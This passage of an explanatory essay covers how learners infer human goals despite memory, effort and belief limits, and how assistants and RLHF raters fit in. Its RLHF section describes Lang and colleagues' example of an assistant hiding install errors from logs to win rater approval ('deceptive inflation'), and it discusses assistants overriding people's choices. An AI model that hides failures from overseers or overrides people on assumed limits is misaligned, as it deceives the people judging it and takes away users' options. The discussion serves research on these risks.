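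Assuming that people use their limited thinking well rules out some of the strange pairs of goals and limits. Such people would not reliably do the opposite of what serves their goal, so this excludes the worker who wants to be hacked and the one who always fails. But the worker whose only goal is to do exactly what they do remains, because that worker always succeeds with almost no thought. To exclude them, the learner also needs a prior over goals, for example that people care more about what happens to their accounts than about writing on a particular piece of paper.

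Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered resource rationality and were sceptical. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. The second objection seems to apply only if behaviour has to be optimal for the environment in which humans evolved. The version Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose can use whatever goal the person has.

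More worryingly, a learner can justify almost any action by assuming some cost of thinking. If it is free to choose C, the cost of running a mental procedure, it can make any procedure the best one by raising the cost of all the others.

Suppose a worker knows how to use their password manager but writes the password on a note anyway. To someone who cares about security, the manager is worth −1 and the note −3. If the learner assumes that opening the manager takes this worker 3 units of effort, the note becomes the better choice even though the worker cares about security. If the worker picks a weak password, which is worth −10, the learner can assume that opening the manager takes 10 units of effort and writing the password down takes 8. No choice of password would then lead this learner to conclude that the worker is indifferent. It would be as unable to learn from the worker's choices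 as the learner that assumed perfect memory and attributed everything to indifference.

The costs therefore have to be estimated from something other than the action they are supposed to explain. Researchers can time people opening a password manager, or count how many logins they need before they remember a code, as Bonneau and Schechter did. A learner can also assume that a cost has a particular form and check whether one setting fits many different choices. Rawat and Rust describe work of this kind by Hoiles and colleagues, in which the cost of information follows a fixed formula. The method tests whether any reward is consistent with people's choices once that cost is included. Because the choices can fail this test, the method is much better than inventing a cost after the fact.

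### Are easy decisions better evidence?

The learner might also give more weight to decisions that a limit is unlikely to affect. In one example from the discussion of Christiano's problem, a person turns down an offer to be shot in the foot, and the learner can safely infer that they value their foot. The person might instead have to say whether some very distant digit of pi is even, and be shot in the foot if they get it wrong. If they do get it wrong, a learner that assumes people have unlimited computing power would infer that they wanted to be shot.

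Nobody can work out such a digit in their head, so the person has to guess and has a 0.5 probability of being wrong whether or not they want to keep their foot. A wrong answer therefore leaves the learner's beliefs about the person's goal unchanged. The simple refusal is likely only if the person wants to keep their foot, so it is strong evidence that they do.

This seems right, and it doesn't require a detailed model of how people think. But the learner must know which decisions are easy for people, which is already a belief about their limits. A computer can easily calculate distant digits of pi, and can remember twelve random letters even more easily. A learner that judged difficulty by its own abilities would wrongly class choosing a password as an easy decision for people.

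Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead give more weight to decisions that people make after long deliberation. The two approaches are compatible if what matters is whether the person thought enough for the decision they faced. A moment's thought is enough for a question about one's foot, and months of viewings are enough for buying a house, but a quick answer about pi involves too little thought, and an hour more wouldn't help much. Steinhardt and Evans mention a related proposal to treat the choices people make after sufficient reflection as a guide to their values, but consider it hard to turn into a practical and safe algorithm.

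There may also be too few easy decisions to learn from. People rarely face a simple choice between a break-in and no break-in. They usually face choices like the one at the monitor, where what they do depends on memory, rules and effort as well as their goal. The strange pairs also explain both easy and hard decisions, since somebody who reliably gets the opposite of what they want would also do so when asked about their foot. So the learner has to assume that people get easy decisions right. That seems hard to object to, but it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say the learner can't do without.

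### Learning the biases from tasks with known goals

If a person's goals are known in some tasks, a learning algorithm can model how they go wrong in those tasks and use that model to infer their goals in others. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this in simulation by replacing the fixed behavioural model with a neural network that could learn how a person plans.

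The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Of the 12 kinds of person, one planned perfectly, two were hyperbolic discounters like Alice and Beth, one looked only a short way ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner saw 8,000 policies from one kind of person. Shah and colleagues then worked out the best plan for the reward the learner inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan would earn.

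| What the learner had | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The true goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| No true goals, but a planner that started out near-optimal | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption of softmax noise | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption of perfect planning | 67.0% |
| No true goals and no starting point | 2.6% |

So learning the biases helped even when the learner had no known goals and could only assume that people plan fairly well. Nearly all of the benefit depended on that assumption. Without it, as the last row shows, the learner could pair almost any planner with almost any reward, and the rewards it inferred were close to worthless.

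The learner in the last row was also the best at predicting behaviour. On new grids, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the same learner with a near-optimal start. For the short-sighted planner, the figures were 62.8% and 56.1%. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can predict perfectly and still infer the wrong goal. This result is a milder case from an ordinary experiment.

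Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed. Their neural network only approximates planning, which reduced the reward it earned. When the person was a perfect planner, a learner with an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the network-based learner with known goals earned 86.9%. The exact algorithm also earned more for every biased person without noise, even though it assumed near-perfect planning. But it earned far less for some of the noisy ones, including only 8.7% for the noisy but otherwise unbiased planner. Better networks would presumably narrow the gap.

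The method assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, because people may have different habits for different kinds of task. For example, someone who forgets passwords may remember phone numbers well. The experiment used only simulated people, none of whom had a poor memory.

Somebody also has to know the goals in the training tasks, which is sometimes a reasonable assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win. Given that goal, the researchers could infer what the players believed about where to serve, and argued that distorted beliefs explained their poor choices. But assumptions about goals can be wrong even in paid experiments. A learner that assumed Bonneau and Schechter's participants wanted to log in as quickly as possible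 would have wrongly inferred that the four who hid what they had learned had poor memories.

### Lifting the limit

The most direct approach is to remove the limit and see what the person does. Rawat and Rust explain that economists also want to see people in more than one environment, because setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits someone's behaviour perfectly. For the forgetful worker who cares about security, this gives about 0 for writing a note, −7 for a weak password and −8 for memorising a strong one. These are the worker's real utilities plus 3, but they now reward the acts themselves, as if the worker simply liked writing notes.

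The two explanations predict different behaviour if the worker's memory improves. The real worker would then memorise a strong password 88% of the time, while a worker who loved writing notes would keep writing them. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover someone's rewards, up to a constant. However, the proof concerns rational people, and Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on boundedly rational people.

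It's easier to install a password manager than to improve someone's memory. Suppose that with the manager the chance of a break-in is 1%, nobody forgets anything, and using it takes no effort. For a forgetful worker who cares, the options are now worth −1 for the manager, −3 for a note, −10 for a weak password and −11 for memorising a strong one. With β = 1, they adopt the manager with probability

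e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3) + e^(−10) + e^(−11)) = 0.88.

A forgetful worker who doesn't care is indifferent between the password manager, the note and the weak password, so they adopt the manager 33% of the time. A forgetful worker who cares adopts it 88% of the time. After the original note, the learner that accounts for the worker's memory put the probability that they care at 67%. If the worker then adopts the manager, the odds that they care are multiplied by 0.88 / 0.33, which raises the probability to 84%. If they write another note instead, it falls to 42%.

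The test also works when the learner isn't told how good the worker's memory is. After one note, the learner assigned a probability of 57% to the worker caring and 77% to the worker having limited memory. If the worker adopts the password manager, these rise to 79% and 88%, because someone who cares and has a perfect memory would be just as happy to memorise the password as to use the manager.

But the test presupposes a good deal. To begin with, the manager has to remove the old limit without adding a new one. In reality it may take effort to learn, or it may save effort by filling in passwords automatically. This table shows what happens to the 67% if using the manager costs or saves everyone two units:

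| Effort of using the manager | "Cares" if they adopt it | "Cares" if they write another note |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 2 | 71% | 25% |
| None | 84% | 42% |
| Costs 2 | 94% | 68% |

If the manager is convenient, people will adopt it whether or not they care about security, so adoption is little evidence that they care. If it's a nuisance, a second note is almost no evidence either way, and a learner that overlooked the nuisance would wrongly lower its estimate to 42%. That learner would be repeating the original mistake, this time by ignoring the effort of using a password manager rather than the effort of remembering. The learner needs an independent measurement of how much effort the manager takes, just as it needed one for the effort of thinking.

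The person must also know about the manager, trust it and be free to refuse it. If the employer makes it compulsory, everyone adopts it, so adoption is no evidence of their goals. The person's goal must also stay the same. Someone who receives security training along with the software may start to care about break-ins for the first time, and then their later behaviour is poor evidence of why they wrote the note.

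Finally, the learner has to assume that the person uses their new abilities to pursue their goal. The worker with β = −1, who wants to be hacked but acts against that goal, would also adopt the manager 88% of the time. The test can therefore distinguish a forgetful worker from an indifferent one only after something else has ruled out this kind of worker.

Some evidence suggests that predictions of this kind can succeed with real people. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which researchers fitted a model only to people who hadn't received an intervention, and the model accurately predicted how the intervention changed the behaviour of people who had. They add that this depends on the identifying assumptions being at least approximately correct.

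Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which the test would give the wrong answer. Bob has smoked for years and would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he'd start again whatever happened. A learner that offered him the treatment and saw him refuse would infer that he values smoking, however many such experiments it ran. The treatment would remove the addiction only if Bob took it, and the beliefs that stop him from taking it are limits too.

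## What should an AI system do with an action that reflects a limit?

An assistant working for Bob or the office worker has to act before anyone has established what that person wants. The office worker is the easier case. Suppose the assistant can see the note on the monitor and change the worker's account settings.

### Four responses to the note

The assistant could write the worker's next password on a note too. It could infer that the worker doesn't care about security, and so let them use a short, weak password and log them out less often, which saves them one unit of effort. It could infer that the worker does care, and take the note down. Or it could store the password itself and fill it in at each login, which serves the worker's purpose in a way they couldn't manage alone.

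This table shows how each response turns out for a forgetful worker, with the same invented utilities as before:

| The assistant's response | Worker who cares | Worker who doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the practice | −3 | 0 |
| Relaxes security | −9 | 1 |
| Removes the note | −10.3 | 0 |
| Stores the password itself | −1 | 0 |

Copying leaves the worker where they were. It does no new harm, but it wastes the assistant's better memory.

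Relaxing security gains one unit if the worker doesn't care and loses six if they do, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that they care is below one in seven, or about 14%. The perfect-memory learner's estimate of that probability is 26% after one note and 11% after two, so an assistant built on this learner would relax security after seeing the second note.

The assistant that removes the note correctly infers that the worker cares about security. But it also assumes they have a perfect memory, so it expects them to memorise a strong password, which would improve their outcome from −3 to −1. The worker can't do that reliably. Without the note, a weak password is worth −10 to them and memorising a strong one is worth −11. With β = 1, they choose the weak one 73% of the time and end up with −10.3 on average. With these numbers, that is slightly worse than what they get from the assistant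 that misread their goal. The average also leaves out the first morning, when a worker who never learned the current password can't log in.

An assistant can make a milder version of this mistake by suggesting a strong password and leaving the person to remember it. *Understanding Password Preferences, Memorability, and Security through a Human-Centered Lens* (2026) found that AI-generated passwords were stronger but less memorable than ones people made up. The study had only 15 participants and used fictional websites, but the opposite result would be surprising.

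Storing the password gains two units if the worker cares and loses nothing if they don't, so the assistant can offer it without working out which is true. This is a big advantage because goals are hard to separate from limits. But the note should stay up until the store works on every machine the worker uses. The store is also a new target, and if it raised the chance of a break-in above 3%, the worker would be better off with the note.

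### Assistants that remind people

An assistant can also support a person's memory with reminders. Zhu and colleagues' assistant in the T-maze adjusted its reminders to each simulated person's forgetfulness, but it was given the person's goal from the start. Newer work gives language models a more realistic version of this task, in which they aren't told the goal.

*MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing smart glasses who walks past the sparkling water in a shop the day after finishing their last bottle. The assistant should remind them then. The paper pairs real first-person video clips with invented year-long diaries, in which only about 0.2% of the text is relevant to the reminder. It counts a response as correct only if the assistant speaks exactly once, at the right moment, with sensible content.

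AI models can write a reminder far more reliably than they can recognize when somebody needs one. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded 96% of the time when the researchers gave it the relevant memory at the right moment. This fell to 38% when it had to choose the moment itself, and to 15% when it had to find the memory. The researchers' system, which searches the diary and then filters out whatever isn't worth an interruption, reached 38% with the same model and 42.4% with a smaller model that they trained further.

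More information about the person's past doesn't necessarily help. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on one test of unprompted help when it could look things up in a record of the past than when it had no record. All three models tested did best with a system that kept a list of things the person still intended to do and checked whether it was time to do them. *ProMemAgent* (2026) similarly instructs its model to stay silent if the person has already dealt with the matter or can't act on it now.

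These systems model what the person has done and still means to do, but not what they remember. In Zeng and colleagues' test, a reminder about the water counts as correct whether or not the shopper was about to reach for a bottle. The scoring therefore doesn't distinguish a forgetful person from one with an excellent memory, who would presumably find the reminders annoying.

### Why not just ask?

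The assistant could ask the worker why the note is there. Critch and Krueger give the example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it, and an intern who knows about the allergy. If the intern assumed that the doctor's beliefs were correct, he would have to conclude that she wanted to harm the patient or that the patient was no longer allergic. It makes more sense for him to infer that she may not know about the allergy and to ask whether she has taken it into account.

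The intern's question is about the patient, not the doctor's memory or competence. It's easy to answer and does some good even if his guess about her is wrong. An assistant could similarly ask the office worker, "Would you like me to store that password?"

But an assistant with the wrong model of the person may see no reason to ask. Suppose the assistant that assumes perfect memory is deciding whether to relax security. After one note, it puts the chance that the worker cares at 26%. It would leave security alone if it couldn't ask, so a truthful answer would be worth 0.74 units to it, because there is a 74% chance of learning that it can safely save the worker a unit of effort. After five notes, it puts the chance that the worker cares at 0.6% and would relax security without asking. It now values an answer at only 0.006 × 6, or about 0.035 units. If an interruption sets the worker back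 0.1 units, the assistant won't ask, although asking would save this worker six. Because it is least likely to ask when it is most wrong, it would do better to ask early or follow a rule of asking before it weakens anything.

People also can't always report their own limits. The office worker probably knows that they forget passwords. But Alice, who put off her task for eight days, would have sincerely said on any of the first seven that she wasn't going to leave it until the last day. The student who underestimates how long a paper takes would honestly give a finishing date that is too early.

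Bob may be in denial about what smoking does to him. Suppose there is a 95% chance that he would say he enjoys smoking if he really values it, and an 80% chance if he doesn't but is in denial. If the odds start out even, hearing him say so raises the probability that he values smoking to only 54%, so the assistant learns almost nothing by interrupting him to ask.

An assistant shouldn't necessarily read more into a person's answer than its literal meaning. Critch and Krueger describe experiments by Milli and Dragan in which robots learning from people did better when they took people literally than when they assumed people were trying to teach them, even though the people sometimes were.

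### Bob's cigarettes

Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant should avoid promoting Bob's smoking, for example by not offering him cigarettes at random moments. They argue that Bob may smoke because he is addicted and not because he values smoking, so an assistant that doesn't encourage him is still serving him. They don't consider this paternalism, because the assistant isn't imposing somebody else's values on Bob.

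Bob's behaviour can't show whether he values smoking, so the argument needs other evidence that he doesn't. Steinhardt and Evans say that people judge this from their experience of addiction and their insight into one another, both of which are hard to write down as formal assumptions.

The assistant in their example also has to do very little. If Bob does love smoking, he loses almost nothing when it waits for him to ask for cigarettes. He would lose much more if it refused to order them when he asked, or threw away the packet in his drawer. The choice between storing the worker's password and removing their note is similar. If the assistant has misjudged the person, it can do serious harm by taking an option away, but little by giving help that leaves their options open.

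The argument for correcting for limits is that an assistant that takes every action at face value makes it easier for people to keep doing what their limits push them into. It would open the reset page for the forgetful user at every login, or keep Bob supplied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aiming for what a person would prefer if they were better informed, and perhaps what they would want after thinking harder. This seems right when the limit is a missing fact. If a thirsty person sets off for a closed cafe, the assistant should tell them it's closed, and few people would call that overriding them.

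Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also explain that the idea fails when preferences change for reasons other than learning. People's preferences drift and adapt to surroundings that may be oppressive or addictive, and people also change them on purpose. In these cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so asking what an informed Bob would want doesn't tell the assistant whether to serve the preferences he had before he took up smoking or the ones he has now. Serving only his current preferences is also dangerous, because the assistant might shift or manipulate them.

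The more general worry is that "you would want this if you were less limited" is very hard to argue with, because the assistant can treat any objection from Bob as another symptom of denial. An assistant that can assume any limit can justify overriding anyone, just as a learner can explain any choice of password by adjusting how much effort it assumes thinking takes. Also, not everyone who builds such systems will mean well. Critch and Krueger warn that detailed models of human thinking can be used for manipulation, and point out that social media platforms already use models of their users to build addictive features.

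They also describe two rules for when a machine should defer to a person. The first is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the machine. The second is to defer when the person will believe that the machine should have deferred. The rules give different answers when somebody is wrong but still wants the final say because they want people to stay in control. An assistant that is sure about lung cancer could override Bob under the first rule, but the second would forbid it if he feels strongly about making his own decisions.

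Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that assistants follow an agreed standard of good assistance instead of trying to satisfy preferences directly. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to be certain about what a person values, and that when a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. The person's values can still take priority over an immediate request, and the assistant might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger. This description is sensible, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when Bob asks for a packet of cigarettes.

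Bob could settle it himself by asking the assistant in advance to refuse. The refusal would then carry out his own plan, as taking the long way to the cafe carried out Beth's. If he asks on Sunday and changes his mind on Wednesday, the assistant has to choose which request to follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that weighting a person's past, present and future selves raises difficult questions. Delaying the change by a day may be as good a compromise as any. If Bob makes no such request in advance, the evidence for overriding him has to come from something other than his smoking.

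The note is a little different because a break-in also harms the employer and colleagues. The employer can forbid notes on monitors without claiming to know what the worker really wants, but it should give the worker another way to log in.

### Raters who see only part of the work

People's limits also affect assistants during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train most chat assistants, human raters compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A learner infers a reward function from their choices, usually with the softmax model, and the developers then train the system to maximise it. The learner is trying to infer the raters' goals, but the raters have limited time, limited knowledge and often a limited view of what the system did. If the learner ignores these limits, it will treat whatever looks good to the raters as what they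 want.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when raters see only part of the work. In their example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log afterwards. The assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. When the log contains no message about a package, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the errors.

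Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a skipped package is worth 0, a failure with visible errors −3, and a hidden failure −4, because nobody knows to fix it. A rater who sees a quiet log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values the log at 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8. With β = 1, they prefer the quiet log to the visible failure 90% of the time. A learner that assumes the rater saw everything infers that hiding a failure is 2.2 units better than showing it, when it is actually one unit worse. The rater would favor the quiet log unless they thought a hidden failure was at least 75% likely.

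In general, let G(s) be the true value of everything that happened, s, and let o be the part the rater sees. The learner ends up with

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), where the sum runs over everything that might have happened,

and B is the probability the rater gives to each possibility after seeing o. The system therefore learns to do what the rater believes is good. The rater's goal, G, is in the formula, but the learner never separates it from B. The perfect-memory learner made the same mistake when it treated the effects of forgetting as part of the worker's goal.

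Lang and colleagues prove that this leads to at least one of two faults whenever the system settles on behaviour that the rater would judge best but that isn't. The proof assumes that the number of comparisons is unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the rater. One fault is deceptive inflation, in which the system gains approval by making the rater overestimate its behaviour more. The other is overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its behaviour. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much work they did, when spending 15 minutes on that would have left time to plan the next steps.

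They then tested a learner that knows B and allows for it. Here is what the system learned to do with the second of two packages in four simulated cases:

| What the rater believes when the log is quiet | Learner that ignores the rater's view | Learner that models it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a hidden failure | Installs and hides errors | Installs and hides errors |
| 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs with errors visible | Skips the package (best) |
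| 90% chance of a successful install | Skips the package | Installs with a short log (best) |
| 10% chance of a successful install | Installs with a very long log | Installs with a short log (best) |

Modelling the rater's view led to the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while ignoring it never did. Modelling failed in the first row because a successful install looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices can't show that they would prefer the assistant not to suppress them. Lang and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the second row and attribute the good result there to luck.

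If no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the learner's model of B causes only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate did not find this to be true of small errors in the discount rate. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, however, the raters were simulated and the learner knew exactly what they believed. Lang and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and doubt that real people form beliefs about every detail of a complex situation. As evidence from actual language models, they cite Wen and colleagues and Denison and colleagues, who found that training led to deceptive behaviour when raters had a partial view or too little time.

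### What raters think the system can do

Raters who see everything may still judge what they see by what they expect to happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If a rater prefers that road because they overestimate how well the car drives, the car may learn to take it and drive off the edge.

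To see whether such beliefs affect real preferences, the researchers recruited 259 people to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched it drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

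People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video, and the analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about. So the study is decent evidence that beliefs about the car matter, but it doesn't show how far ordinary raters' beliefs are from the truth.

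A learner that ignores these beliefs could infer that the people who saw the crash like slow driving. It would then keep driving slowly after the car had improved, when they might well want it to speed up.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters who were wrong about how often a system makes random moves. The system had to cross a small grid to reach a goal worth 200 while avoiding two cliffs worth −200. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.4 with a rater who knew this. With a rater who thought none were random, it learned to walk too close to the cliffs, which lowered its average to −8.5. The system did best with a correctly informed rater at three of the four rates of random moves tested. The exception was 10%, where it averaged 3.1 with a rater who thought it made no random moves and 1.5 with one who knew the true rate.

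They recommend that developers tell raters about a system's known weaknesses, or show them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Either would correct raters' beliefs before they state a preference, so the learner wouldn't have to infer those beliefs afterwards. Their experiment suggests that a short video can shift preferences, though they didn't train a car on the results. It also suggests that a developer could make raters less cautious by choosing a flattering video.
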